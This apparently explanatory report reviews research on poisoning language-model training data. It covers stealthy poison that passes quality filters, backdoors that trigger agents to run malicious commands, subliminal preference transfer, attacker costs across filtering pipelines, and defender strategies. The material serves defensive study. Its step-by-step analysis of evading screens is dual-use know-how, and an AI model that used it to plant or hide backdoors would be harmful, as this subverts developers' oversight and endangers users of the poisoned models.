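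Provenance can still help when poisoned documents share a source. If a screen flags one page, a developer can inspect everything else from the same domain, and could remove 250 poisoned pages on a single site together. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the pages over 250 unrelated domains, which would cost $2,500 at an assumed $10 per domain, or less with free blogging platforms.

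## How do attackers make poison look like ordinary text, and what does it cost them?

If an attacker has owned a website from the start, the defender has little to judge it by except the text itself. Stealthy poison has the effect the attacker wants on the model but resembles ordinary writing closely enough to pass screening.

To pass as ordinary text, poison has to avoid several giveaways. An odd string, such as a made-up trigger word, stands out in word counts. A repeated template lets a defender who finds one poisoned document search for the rest. A language-model judge can flag explicit bad content, such as a malicious command. And a defender who guesses the target behaviour can search for documents that mention it.

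Attackers can easily avoid odd strings and repetition. The 40-word paragraph in the home-server guide can use everyday words, and a language model can write a different paragraph for every page. Whether the attacker can also avoid bad content depends on the goal. A paragraph that praises one brand of router looks like an honest opinion, but to make an agent run a malicious command, the attacker normally needs a document that connects the command with the trigger. Leaving out the target behaviour altogether is hardest, because the model then has to learn something that isn't in any document.

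### Poison that leaves out what it teaches

Researchers were designing poison to evade defences well before today's language models. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang beat defences that remove suspicious examples before training, though only on simple classification tasks. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues proposed poisoned text that never contains the trigger phrase, so searching the data for that phrase does not find the poison.

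*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to pre-training, to help the owner of a dataset prove that a developer had trained on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens, then adds text to the dataset that teaches a model to connect the two, although the full secret appears nowhere in the data. The researchers selected this text so that training on it would change a model's parameters in much the same way as training on the secret itself.

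They pre-trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, 0.003% of them poisoned. They then entered the secret prompt and counted how many tokens of the response were among the model's 20 likeliest predictions. For five-token responses, the share was 20% in the smallest model, 80% in the middle one and 100% in the largest. A random token has only a 20 in 49,136 chance of being among those predictions, so luck doesn't explain the results. This is enough proof for a dataset owner, but an attacker usually needs the model to produce the response, which is harder.

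Bouaziz and colleagues hid the purpose of their poison but did not try to make the text look natural, and it reads as word salad. The sample they print repeats fragments of a secret response, though never the whole of it. When they ran a published quality classifier on the poisoned samples, it rated every one as low quality. They also say that a perplexity filter would work, but this is harder to judge because they report an average perplexity of 8.6 and give no figure for clean text. That value would be surprisingly low for word salad unless it is a logarithm.

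Hiding the secret also made the attack less effective than putting it straight into the data, as Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge. It took more work too, because they first needed a clean model trained in a similar way to the target. The two models didn't have to match exactly. Poison designed on the 1.4B model worked on the 135M model, and worked better there than poison designed on another 135M model. The attack also partly survived a change of tokenizer, with an average top-20 accuracy of 59% over two runs.

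The hidden poison needed repetition too. In a test with one secret, the corpus contained about 150,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly nine copies of each of the 64 samples. Dolma 3's removal of repeated passages would probably have deleted most of those copies. In the same test, accuracy fell only from 25% to 20% with four times as much clean text and the same amount of poison, which suggests that the amount of this poison matters more than its share of the corpus.

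The effect lasted through a further billion tokens of clean training, with no loss of accuracy at any size. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test post-training, so we don't know whether the effect would survive in an assistant.

### Dropping the chat labels

Most of the poison in earlier pre-training experiments imitated chats, with labels that a simple rule could find. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison still works without these labels. For three pairs of rivals, such as Citroën and Renault, they wrote short questions with answers that favour one side. They presented these with "user" and "assistant" labels, with "Q" and "A", or as unlabelled plain text.

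They pre-trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3 with the poison mixed in, then instruction-tuned them on clean data. The score is the share of test questions on which a model assigns a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the change in this score, in percentage points, relative to a clean model of the same size when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens.

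| Model size | Chat labels, before tuning | Plain text, before tuning | Chat labels, after tuning | Plain text, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 | +17.7 | +7.4 | +9.0 |
| 150M | +20.1 | +19.4 | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| 260M | +19.6 | +19.6 | +4.9 | +2.0 |
| 709M | +20.7 | +17.4 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 1.3B | +19.0 | +18.2 | +2.6 | −0.3 |

Before instruction tuning, poison without labels worked almost as well as poison with them. At 1.3B, plain text shifted the model by 18.2 points and labelled chats by 19.0. After tuning, plain text no longer had an effect at that size, while labelled chats still shifted the model by 2.6 points. The "Q" and "A" version shifted it by 2.2 points, so an attacker could avoid the most obvious labels and lose very little of the effect.

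The evidence that plain text wears off faster than labelled chats is thin. In the two smallest models, plain text kept more of its effect. Each score rests on only 20 test questions per pair of rivals, so a gap of two or three points could be noise. The test format may also have favoured the labelled chats. Graf and colleagues tested each untuned model in the format of its own poison, but they tested all the tuned models in a chat format, which plain-text poison had never used. Some of the preference may have survived without showing up in that format.

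The clearer pattern is that tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, whatever the format. With labelled chats, the 65M model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

Dropping the labels also conceals the poison only modestly, because the plain text still contains the explicit claim that one brand is better. A defender who suspected a campaign for Citroën could search for that claim.

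### How much of this poison a model needs

Graf and colleagues report their poison as a share of tokens, but their results can also be compared by amount. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share a model ten times larger was trained on ten times as much poison. Multiplying share by corpus size gives two pairs of runs in which the amount was nearly equal and the share differed tenfold. All four runs used labelled chats, and the shifts are those measured before tuning.

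| Model size | Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

Similar amounts of poison produced similar shifts, even when clean text diluted them ten times as much. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a large corpus does not protect a model from planted opinions. Larger models may learn faster from each example, which would mask some of the effect of dilution. A likely reason for the similar shifts is that very few pages in Dolma 3 compare Citroën with Renault, so little of the clean text contradicts the poison.

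An attacker who poisons the data through comments would still have to post a lot of them. At about 50 tokens per comment, 284,000 tokens is around 5,700 comments in the final corpus. If about 4% of posted comments survive extraction and filtering, as in Graf and colleagues' simulation, the attacker would have to post around 140,000. After instruction tuning, the 709M model trained on this much poison was only 1.5 points above the clean one.

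### A rule stated in ordinary prose

Hu and colleagues found that poison worked better when it avoided the chat format. They compared imitation conversations, in which an assistant responds to the trigger by running the malicious command, with documents such as changelogs and forum answers that state the connection between trigger and command as a fact. Poison made up 0.1% of the corpus in both cases. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the 4B agent succeeded 92.7% of the time using documents and 3.2% using conversations. With the odd-punctuation trigger, the rates were 10.5% for documents and 0.0% for conversations.

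Hu and colleagues suggest that conversations teach a habit of responding, which clean conversations in post-training overwrite, while prose teaches a claim that the model treats as true and that nothing in post-training contradicts. This would explain the gap, but they didn't test it directly. The prose also came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, which may account for part of the difference.

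The effect also grew with model size, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found after tuning. With the prose version and the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6B parameters to 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why the trends were opposite. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts to plant a general preference, while Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents on thousands of topics to plant one specific action.

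The file-path trigger is harder to screen for than a rare string. It worked just as well on paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a pattern instead of memorising a list. It was also far more successful than the odd-punctuation trigger, but its test was easier. The file-path prompts were setup requests, and the example in the paper asks for a remote setup script, so running a downloaded script was already a natural response. The odd-punctuation prompts were unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that resembled a download or installation.

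Hu and colleagues argue that their prose leaves filters little to detect. They infer this from how they wrote the documents and did not run filters on them, and the claim seems somewhat overstated. The documents have no chat labels or shared template, but they contain the malicious command, which always fetches a script from the same address. A defender could look for commands that point to the same obscure server across many unrelated documents. Genuine installation guides contain similar commands, so someone would have to check who controls each address, but that is much easier than checking every guide.

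The prose version also needs a lot of poison. With the odd-punctuation trigger, a model given 0.1% poison ran the command on 20.0% of prompts, while a model given 0.01% did so on 0.8%. Even at 0.1%, the rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three otherwise identical runs, and an attacker can't repeat the developer's training run to get a higher rate.

### Poison that an informed judge can't find

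The best-hidden poison so far comes from work on fine-tuning. Phantom Transfer, by Draganov and colleagues, builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from unrelated text such as lists of numbers. Subliminal learning seemed to require both models to share the same starting point. In Phantom Transfer, a model with a hidden preference for a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom writes very short answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers remove answers that noticeably refer to the target. The remaining answers look like a dataset for teaching brevity, but models from other families that train on them still pick up the preference.

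Even the strengthened screens found very little of this poison. Across four targets, a judge told about the attack caught 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and a word-frequency screen that compares the data with a clean copy caught 4.3% to 5.4%. The basic judge wrongly flags 7.8% of clean data and the basic word-frequency screen 3.6%, so these catch rates are about what random flagging would catch.

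The next table shows how often the trained models named the target when asked for their favourite country, religion or leader. Each average covers 16 runs across four models and four targets. Models trained on clean data named the target 0.25% of the time.

| Treatment of the data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, informed | 52.8% |
| Judge, informed | 47.7% |
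| Paraphrase every answer | 35.9% |

Paraphrasing cut average success by about a third, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they describe the reductions from both the judge and paraphrasing as marginal. Compared with random removal, paraphrasing cut GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24% and of Stalin from 59% to 22%, but the same model's mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

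Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison. It sorted answers into five classes (clean, or one of the four targets) and was right about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets. The answers therefore contain a detectable pattern, but a single answer contains too little of it to be classified confidently. A defender might do better by comparing large batches of answers from different sources, and the researchers recommend auditing whole distributions as well as checking provenance and testing the finished model.

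Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. The judge should have removed overt hints, and paraphrasing should have removed any particular words that carried it. The researchers also made datasets by directly pushing a model's internal state towards the target while it wrote. These datasets expressed the preference openly but mostly transferred it less well, so overt poison isn't always stronger.

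### Why Phantom Transfer may not carry over to pre-training

The main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned. An attacker who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset might be able to do this, but nobody can poison every example in a web corpus.

Mixing in clean data greatly weakens this attack. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for a story, named Catholicism more than half the time. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a follow-up post by the same researchers, reports that mixing such answers half and half with clean ones left no effect. Even without clean data, poisoned answers to constrained questions, such as arithmetic, had a much weaker effect.

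This fits the earlier finding that success tracks the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, probably because clean answers compete with the poison. It need not contradict the Citroën results, since most pages in a web corpus say nothing about which car is better. An attacker who plants a specific claim therefore has much less clean text to overcome than one who relies on a faint tone spread over everything.

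A trigger may reduce how much clean data counteracts the poison. Draganov and colleagues made a version of the attack in which mentioning Ronald Reagan makes the model express fondness for Catholicism, and it worked when half the data was clean. The clean half presumably contained few examples of how to respond to mentions of Reagan. But the poisoned half is still 500 times the 0.1% used in the pre-training experiments.

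The attack is also unpredictable. The same method had a 96% success rate for Reagan on Qwen3-14B but 6% on Gemma-4-12B. Linking Reagan to Catholicism worked much better than the reverse. Without a trigger, poison that is hard to spot in the data is easy to detect in the finished model. When an auditing model asked such models directly about their favourite things, it flagged something unusual in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a clean model. It did substantially worse on models with the trigger.

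### The trade-off

An attacker wants poison that is hidden, strong, effective in small amounts and able to last through post-training. The poison in each study above has some of these properties.

| Study and setting | Hidden from screening? | Effect | Amount | Survives post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouaziz and colleagues, pre-training up to 1.4B | No: a quality classifier caught all of it | Secret response among likely predictions | 0.003% of tokens | Not tested |
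| Graf and colleagues, plain text, pre-training up to 1.3B | Partly: no labels, but the claim is open | +18.2 points at 1.3B | 0.1% of tokens | Not at 1.3B |
| Hu and colleagues, prose, pre-training up to 4B | Not tested: no labels, but the command is visible | 92.7% of file-path prompts at 4B | 0.1% of tokens | Yes |
| Draganov and colleagues, fine-tuning | Yes: screens caught at most 6% | 47.7% after the informed judge | Normally 100% of examples | Not applicable: the poison enters during post-training |

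None of the existing attacks shows all four properties together in pre-training. Hu and colleagues come closest, with a strong poison that survived post-training, but nobody has measured how much of it a screen would catch, and it became far weaker in small amounts. The combination may still be possible, since no one seems to have tried seriously to find it. The attacks also have different goals, so their drawbacks can't simply be added together.

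The drawbacks of disguising poison vary by method. Removing chat labels barely weakened the attack before tuning, and writing the poison as prose made it stronger. The drawbacks were large when researchers tried to hide the target behaviour itself. Bouaziz and colleagues needed a stand-in model and produced garbled text, while Draganov and colleagues relied on poisoning a large share of the dataset.

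Draganov and colleagues ask in their post whether more sophisticated behaviours need a larger "mass" of poison, but they admit that neither sophistication nor mass has an agreed measure. One commenter objects that sophistication also depends on the model's abilities, since no amount of poison can make a model carry out a plan it isn't capable of. Without agreed measures of sophistication and mass, a defender can't work out from these experiments how much well-hidden poison it would take to plant a given behaviour.

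## Why do defences differ between corpora, and does the difference help?

An attacker who writes stealthy poison has to guess which filters developers will use. Filters differ between developers and between web pages and code, and developers revise them over time. This variety could make it harder to get one kind of poison past every filter. How much it helps depends on how different the filters are and on whether the attacker needs to reach every developer.

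### How defences differ, and why

Developers want different things from their data. *FineWeb-Edu* favours educational text, and DCLM favours more conversational text. To build a small language model, *SmolLM2* (2025) trained test models on each. FineWeb-Edu gave better scores on knowledge tests and DCLM on common-sense tests, so *SmolLM2* mixed them 60 to 40.

Nvidia built the *Nemotron-CC* web dataset (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) mainly to get more text. It wanted enough for training runs of 15 trillion tokens, and the filters behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu discard about 90% of the data. Rule-based and perplexity filters had removed 18% of its high-quality text, so Nvidia stopped applying those filters to pages that a classifier rated highly. A well-written page with a short burst of gibberish could therefore skip the perplexity check.

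Defences also differ because of licences, budgets and languages. Su and colleagues left the FineWeb-Edu classifier out of their final pipeline because its training labels came from Llama 3, which raised a licence problem. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents English and French models, describes a classifier trained to read at most 512 tokens of each document. Even with that limit, scoring one corpus of 6.5 billion documents took about 2,800 GPU hours. If the classifier reads from the start of each document, it would miss a poisoned paragraph in the second half of our 1,300-token home-server guide.

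*CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) reports better results on Chinese text with FineWeb-Edu's approach than with DCLM's. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared ten classifiers and found that language can badly distort their scores. DCLM's classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while one of Nvidia's classifiers favoured English. A developer who reused DCLM's classifier on a multilingual crawl would tend to let in non-English pages, poisoned or not, for reasons unrelated to their quality.

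Defences also differ between the sources within one corpus. The StarCoder2 pipeline for code checks for problems such as duplicates, auto-generated files and overlong lines, but not whether the code works. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, it passed nearly all of the poisoning service's code, while DCLM's pipeline passed almost none of the service's text. Annotators found errors in 66.5% of the code documents they checked, and in 65.2% of those the pipeline kept. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes separate second-pass filters for code and for science and technology. Without filters like these, an attacker can target the source with the weakest filtering, provided poison in that source can teach the intended behaviour.

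Filters also change over time, and Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, so developers can run old pages through a new pipeline. Nemotron-CC draws on 99 snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Refiltering can remove poison that earlier developers missed, but it can also admit poison that they removed. For example, FineWeb and Dolma 3 require an English probability of at least 0.65, while Nemotron-CC's version of that check requires only 0.3, alongside a second language detector.

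Finally, the filters within one pipeline examine different signals, such as a page's address, its proportion of symbols or its likeness to good text, but several filters can favour the same poison. The poisoning service's text had a lower median perplexity than FineWeb's (31 against 42) and a higher average score from a FineWeb-Edu classifier (1.21 against 1.14). DCLM's classifier also favoured it. All three measures seem to favour fluent, explanatory writing, so combining them adds little protection against fluent poison.

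### Writing for unknown filters

An attacker who knows the filters can write poison that passes them, but one who doesn't has to pass every filter the developer might plausibly use, and some of those filters' requirements may conflict.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found some evidence of such conflicts. They rebuilt the page format of a blogger's crawler trap, filled it with machine-generated nonsense based on a 19th-century science book, and changed one feature at a time.

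| Page format | Survives C4 | Survives FineWeb | Survives DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 49.2% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| 60 links on each page | 28.6% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at paragraph ends | 7.4% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Common words removed | 49.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| More symbols | 49.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 17.9% | 0.3% | 4.4% |

Shortening the paragraphs was the only change that got any pages past DCLM, but it stopped nearly all of them from passing FineWeb. An attacker choosing between these formats would have to choose which corpus to target.

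A real attacker could look for a page that passes all three pipelines, which the researchers didn't try to do. Their choice of book also lowered some of the survival rates. C4's list of blocked words rejected about half the pages because the book discusses sexual selection, and a different book would have avoided that. An attacker can also write a separate batch of poison for each likely set of filters. Three batches cost about three times as much as one, which is affordable when a language model does the writing.

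### Three pipelines that each pass 5.5%

Suppose three developers each have a pipeline that passes 5.5% of poisoned documents, the rate from the comment simulation by Graf and colleagues. If *k* pipelines each have survival rate *s* and work independently, then

$$P(\text{passes all}) = s^k, \qquad P(\text{passes at least one}) = 1-(1-s)^k$$

| Relationship between the pipelines | Document passes all three | Document passes at least one |
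|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.017% | 15.6% |
| Identical | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Independence makes a document much less likely to reach all three developers, but nearly three times as likely to reach at least one. No single developer is safer, since each pipeline still passes 5.5%. Independence helps people who would be harmed if every model had the same backdoor, for example because they couldn't switch to a clean one.

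Layering filters within one pipeline does protect its owner. A developer who ran all three sets of filters in a row would let through only 0.017% of the poisoned documents, so an attacker who wanted 250 to survive would need to get about 1.5 million to the filters instead of about 4,500.

However, ordinary filters remove clean text almost as readily as poison. In the same simulation, 7.2% of pages with natural comments survived. Three independent filters that strict would leave 0.04% of clean pages, too little for a pre-training corpus. Stacking filters is practical only when they remove a far larger share of poison than of clean text.

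Some developers do the opposite and keep a page if any one filter accepts it. Su and colleagues gave each page the highest of its scores from three classifiers, so one high score was enough. They counted 25% of the text as high quality this way, compared with 9% to 14% using each classifier alone. If a developer accepted whatever passed any of our three independent pipelines, its survival rate would be the 15.6% in the table. Mixing two finished corpora, as the SmolLM2 team did, also lets in documents that only one set of filters would accept.

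### Why the same document doesn't have to reach everyone

The 0.017% figure makes variety between developers look more protective than it is. An attacker who wants to backdoor all three models doesn't need the same documents to survive filtering in all three pipelines. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach each pipeline, about 550 survive in each. These would mostly be different documents, but every developer would still train on more than the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

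Variety helps much more when one pipeline rejects nearly all of a given kind of poison and another accepts it. At the survival rates that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured for the poisoning service's text, getting 250 documents through would take about 490 attempts for C4, 1,900 for FineWeb and 250,000 for DCLM. Reaching all three would take about 500 times as many attempts as reaching C4 alone. The DCLM figure is very rough, because it rests on a single surviving document out of 968.

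An attacker who doesn't mind which of the three they poison needs only the 490. This would suit someone who wants to damage trust in AI models generally, but not someone targeting the model a particular company uses.

The number of sites an attacker uses also matters. Across the ten classifiers that Ostendorff compared, 43% to 62% of the variation in scores was between sites rather than between pages on the same site. If an attacker puts all 250 documents on one site, they will tend to pass or fail together, so one developer might collect most of them and another almost none. Spreading the documents over many sites makes the number that survives more predictable.

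### How independent are the pipelines?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the same poison through several pipelines, but they report the survival rate for each, not how many documents passed more than one. Of the service's text, 13.0% passed FineWeb and 50.8% passed C4, so the share that passed both could be anything from zero to 13.0%. If passing one were independent of passing the other, it would be 6.6%. The protection from using different pipelines is therefore still an inference.

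Their tests of three published attacks suggest that the pipelines are all poor at separating poisoned documents from clean ones. The attacks targeted a review classifier, a code-completion model and an assistant's safety training, and each poisoned document had a clean version for comparison. In every pipeline tested, the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions were within 6.4 percentage points. The rare-word trigger in the reviews did not affect survival in the three text pipelines. It lowered survival by 3.4 points under a perplexity filter, but none of those pipelines includes one.

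Su and colleagues compared the ordinary web pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated as high quality in one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier chose, both chose only 10.1%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone chose 35.4%, and DCLM's alone chose 54.4%.

In a larger sample, the two classifiers selected 8% and 11% of the text. At those rates, the overlap would be about 5% if their choices were independent, and 73% if one classifier's choices all fell within the other's. The observed overlap was 10.1%, much closer to the figure for independence. But this comparison covers only the classifiers, and none of the pages had been written to be selected by both.

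Changing the text extractor also changes which pages survive filtering. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran the same pages through three extractors, applied DCLM's filters to each version, and got different sets of pages.

Other parts of the pipelines are much less independent:

| Corpus | Web source | Extractor | Rule-based filters | Quality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Common Crawl | Trafilatura | Gopher rules, most C4 rules, three of its own | None, except in FineWeb-Edu |
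| DCLM | Common Crawl | Resiliparse | RefinedWeb rules, including Gopher's | Trained on OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 |
| Dolma 3 | Common Crawl | Resiliparse | Length, symbol, repetition and sentence rules | Trained on OpenHermes-2.5, ELI5 and chat data |
| Nemotron-CC | Common Crawl | jusText | Gopher and C4 rules, on lower-rated text only | DCLM's and two of its own |

The Gopher rules come from DeepMind's older Gopher model, and RefinedWeb is an earlier web corpus. Li and colleagues adopted RefinedWeb's rules for DCLM after RefinedWeb did best in a comparison of four open datasets. Developers who test their filters this way may well end up with similar filters.

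The classifiers also overlap in their training data. The DCLM and Dolma 3 classifiers were trained partly on the same examples of good text. Nvidia's two new classifiers were trained on the same 460,000 web pages as FineWeb-Edu's, although Nvidia used different language models to label them.

Some corpora are built directly from others. *GneissWeb* (2025) started from FineWeb and filtered it further. The extra filtering could remove poison that FineWeb's filters missed, but any poison that passed both sets of filters would be in both corpora.

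The most important shared component is Common Crawl. According to Graf and colleagues, it supplies all of DCLM and FineWeb and 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3. Any page that Common Crawl collects therefore becomes a candidate for all three corpora.

Suppose a crawler has a 50% chance of collecting a poisoned page, and the three pipelines are otherwise independent. With three separate crawls, the page would reach all three corpora 0.002% of the time. With one shared crawl, it would reach all three 0.008% of the time, four times as often.

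Developers who run their own crawlers may be more independent than this, but it is hard to know because operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store.

### Should developers keep their filters secret?

Developers have sometimes described their filters in detail. In 2020, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, explained which texts the company had used to train its quality classifier and how it had removed near-duplicates. Nvidia released its new classifiers and a reference version of the Nemotron-CC pipeline. The *Beam* report instead describes two classifiers that its developers trained themselves, which beat DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's on all three of the developers' evaluations. An attacker who practises on the public classifiers would learn less about a pipeline that uses its own.

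Forethought tentatively argues for keeping filtering methods secret. An attacker who can run a filter on their drafts can keep revising until one passes. Forethought suggests that companies restrict knowledge of their methods, even internally, if experiments show that this access gives attackers a large advantage. It proposes testing this by having defenders commit to a set of methods and then letting attackers try repeatedly to get past them.

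The evidence suggests that knowing a corpus's filtering rules helps attackers more when they control more of the page. In the crawler-trap test, ending each paragraph with a full stop raised survival under FineWeb from 16.4% to 91.9%. A site owner who had read FineWeb's rules would know to do this. Someone who can only add comments to other people's pages probably gains less, since feedback from the filters didn't significantly help the comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues.

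Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers were able to simulate attacks on Dolma 3 and find a crawler-trap page in FineWeb only because the developers had published their methods or data. A company that keeps everything private has to find such problems itself, and its pipeline may still contain public tools that an attacker can test against.

A company could reasonably compromise by publishing its ordinary curation steps and keeping the details of any screen aimed at poison private. Researchers could still study most of the pipeline, and an attacker would have no copy of the screen to practise on. The company would need to let a trusted outside auditor test the screen, since nobody else outside the company could check whether it worked.

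Open-data projects can't hide much without giving up their purpose. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can look up these projects' exact sources and run their filtering tools, though nobody has established how much this helps the attacker. A project could keep a final screen private, but anyone could rerun the earlier steps and compare the result with the released corpus to see roughly what the screen had removed.

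Developers of models for less widely used languages have less text to train on, so an attacker can more easily supply a large share of it. This matters most for poison whose effect depends on its share of the data, as in the Phantom Transfer experiments. These developers also have fewer established filters to choose from, and a classifier trained on English may do more harm than good. Their one advantage is that people can check more of a small corpus by hand. At one minute per document, one full-time reader could get through 100,000 documents in about ten months.

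## Does the defender gain by moving after the attacker?

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published results showing how few poisoned documents an attack needs. They justified publication partly by arguing that the attacker chooses the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. Anthropic made the same argument and called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored".

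Moving after the attacker gives the defender an advantage. If an attacker plants a paragraph in the home-server guide in 2026 and a crawler stores the page, the attacker can't revise the stored copy. A developer can screen that copy in 2027 with a detector that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the paragraph, and can also test the finished model. But the developer gains only if the screening or testing reveals something.

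The argument supports publishing the study only with regard to poison that is already on the web. Anyone who plans an attack after reading the study knows to aim for 250 documents instead of 100. Souly and colleagues also gave other reasons for publishing: the attacks they used were already in the literature, they released no code or data that would help an attacker, and they had not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training.

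### The order of moves as a game

Suppose an attacker chooses a poison *p*, a developer chooses a filter *d*, and *u*(*p*, *d*) is the probability that the filter stops the attack. If the developer has to commit first and the attacker can see the filter, the attacker will pick the poison that the filter handles worst. If the developer sees the poison first, the developer can pick the best filter against it. The developer never does worse in the second case:

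$$\max_d \min_p u(p,d) \;\leq\; \min_p \max_d u(p,d)$$

For any filter $d_0$ and any poison $p_0$, the worst result of $d_0$ against all poisons is at most $u(p_0, d_0)$, and the best result any filter gets against $p_0$ is at least $u(p_0, d_0)$. The first result therefore never exceeds the second, even when $d_0$ is the best filter and $p_0$ is the most dangerous poison.

A small example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are two poisons, a page of random tokens and a false claim in fluent prose. One filter stops only the random tokens and another stops only the false claim. Each filter also discards clean text, and the developer can use only one.

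| What the two sides know | Chance that the developer stops the attack |
|---|---|
| The developer recognises the poison before choosing a filter | 100% |
| Neither side knows the other's choice | 50% |
| The attacker knows the filter before choosing a poison | 0% |

In the middle row, each side does best by choosing at random, because the other could exploit any predictable pattern. Choosing months after the attacker doesn't help the developer unless it has some information about the poison.

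The defender gains less from moving second when its information is partial. If a test identifies the kind of poison correctly 70% of the time, a developer who follows it stops the attack 70% of the time. A developer who could run both filters would always stop the attack, whichever side moved first. Real pipelines contain many filters, but none described so far reliably stops a false claim in fluent prose.

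### Later models that defeated earlier poison

The clearest evidence for the defender's advantage comes from face recognition, where people poison their own photos to protect their privacy. Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey make tiny changes to a person's photos before the person posts them. If a company scrapes these photos and trains a model on them, the model is supposed to fail to recognise the person in unaltered photos. In this report's terms, the person is the attacker and the company is the defender.

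In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both tools on pictures of 530 celebrities. An ordinary model misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and protected people 55% to 77% of the time. Because the tools are public, they could alter other people's photos themselves and train a model on the original and altered versions. This model recognised protected people as accurately as unprotected people. They also trained a detector that found altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

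A company could also wait for newer models. Fawkes, first released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, did fool MagFace, but it failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP, a general image model, that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so this failure has more to do with the kind of model than with time. To test the effect of time more directly, the researchers altered ordinary images to fool four image classifiers that were state of the art in 2015. The alterations also fooled other classifiers from that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

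People who had used the old version of Fawkes couldn't restore their protection by switching to the new one. The new version raised the error rate to 100% on the model it was designed to fool, but the rate was only 6% when half of a person's pictures had the old protection and half had the new.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the general strategy a retroactive defence. Once a company finds a training method that resists the poison used up to some date, it can train only on pictures from before that date. Faces change slowly, so the old pictures remain useful for years. The poison therefore has to work against every future model, each of which only has to resist poison that already exists.

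Tools meant to protect artists have similar problems. They alter artworks slightly so that an image generator trained on them can't copy the artist's style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues bypassed all the popular tools they tested with simple, widely available techniques, such as enlarging the image with upscaling software (*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, 2024).

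### Why text is harder for the defender

A face-recognition company knows who is in each picture, so it can use ordinary photos to check whether a defence has worked. A language model developer doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure the attack's success before and after applying a defence. It can see the whole corpus but doesn't know which part is poisoned.

The two kinds of poison also work differently. Fawkes and LowKey exploit quirks of particular models, which a new model may not share. Hu and colleagues' documents state a rule in plain language, and their larger models followed it more often. A developer who waits for a better model might therefore make this kind of poison more effective, but could also use that model to screen the data.

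Ignoring recent data also does more harm to a language model than to a facial recognition system, which can still identify people from ten-year-old photos. A language model trained only on text that old would contain no information about recent events or software.

A developer can still re-screen stored text when someone discovers a new attack. This should work well if the attack has a recognisable feature, such as a command that always contacts the same server. That expectation is an inference from how the attacks work, though, because no one seems to have published a case in which re-screening an old text corpus found planted poison that earlier filters had missed.

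### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

If screening fails, the developer can still try to remove the poison's effect through later training on clean data. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, using the backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They gave a nearly finished model five batches of poison, then trained it on clean text for the roughly 1,000 batches left in its original schedule. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. On such a curve, each doubling removes about the same number of percentage points, so the last part of the backdoor takes the longest to remove.

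The clean phase was less than 1% of the full training run, so the experiment doesn't show what a much longer clean phase would do. In other runs, the backdoor faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had spread the poison across batches. They tested only three arrangements, which were too few to work out why.

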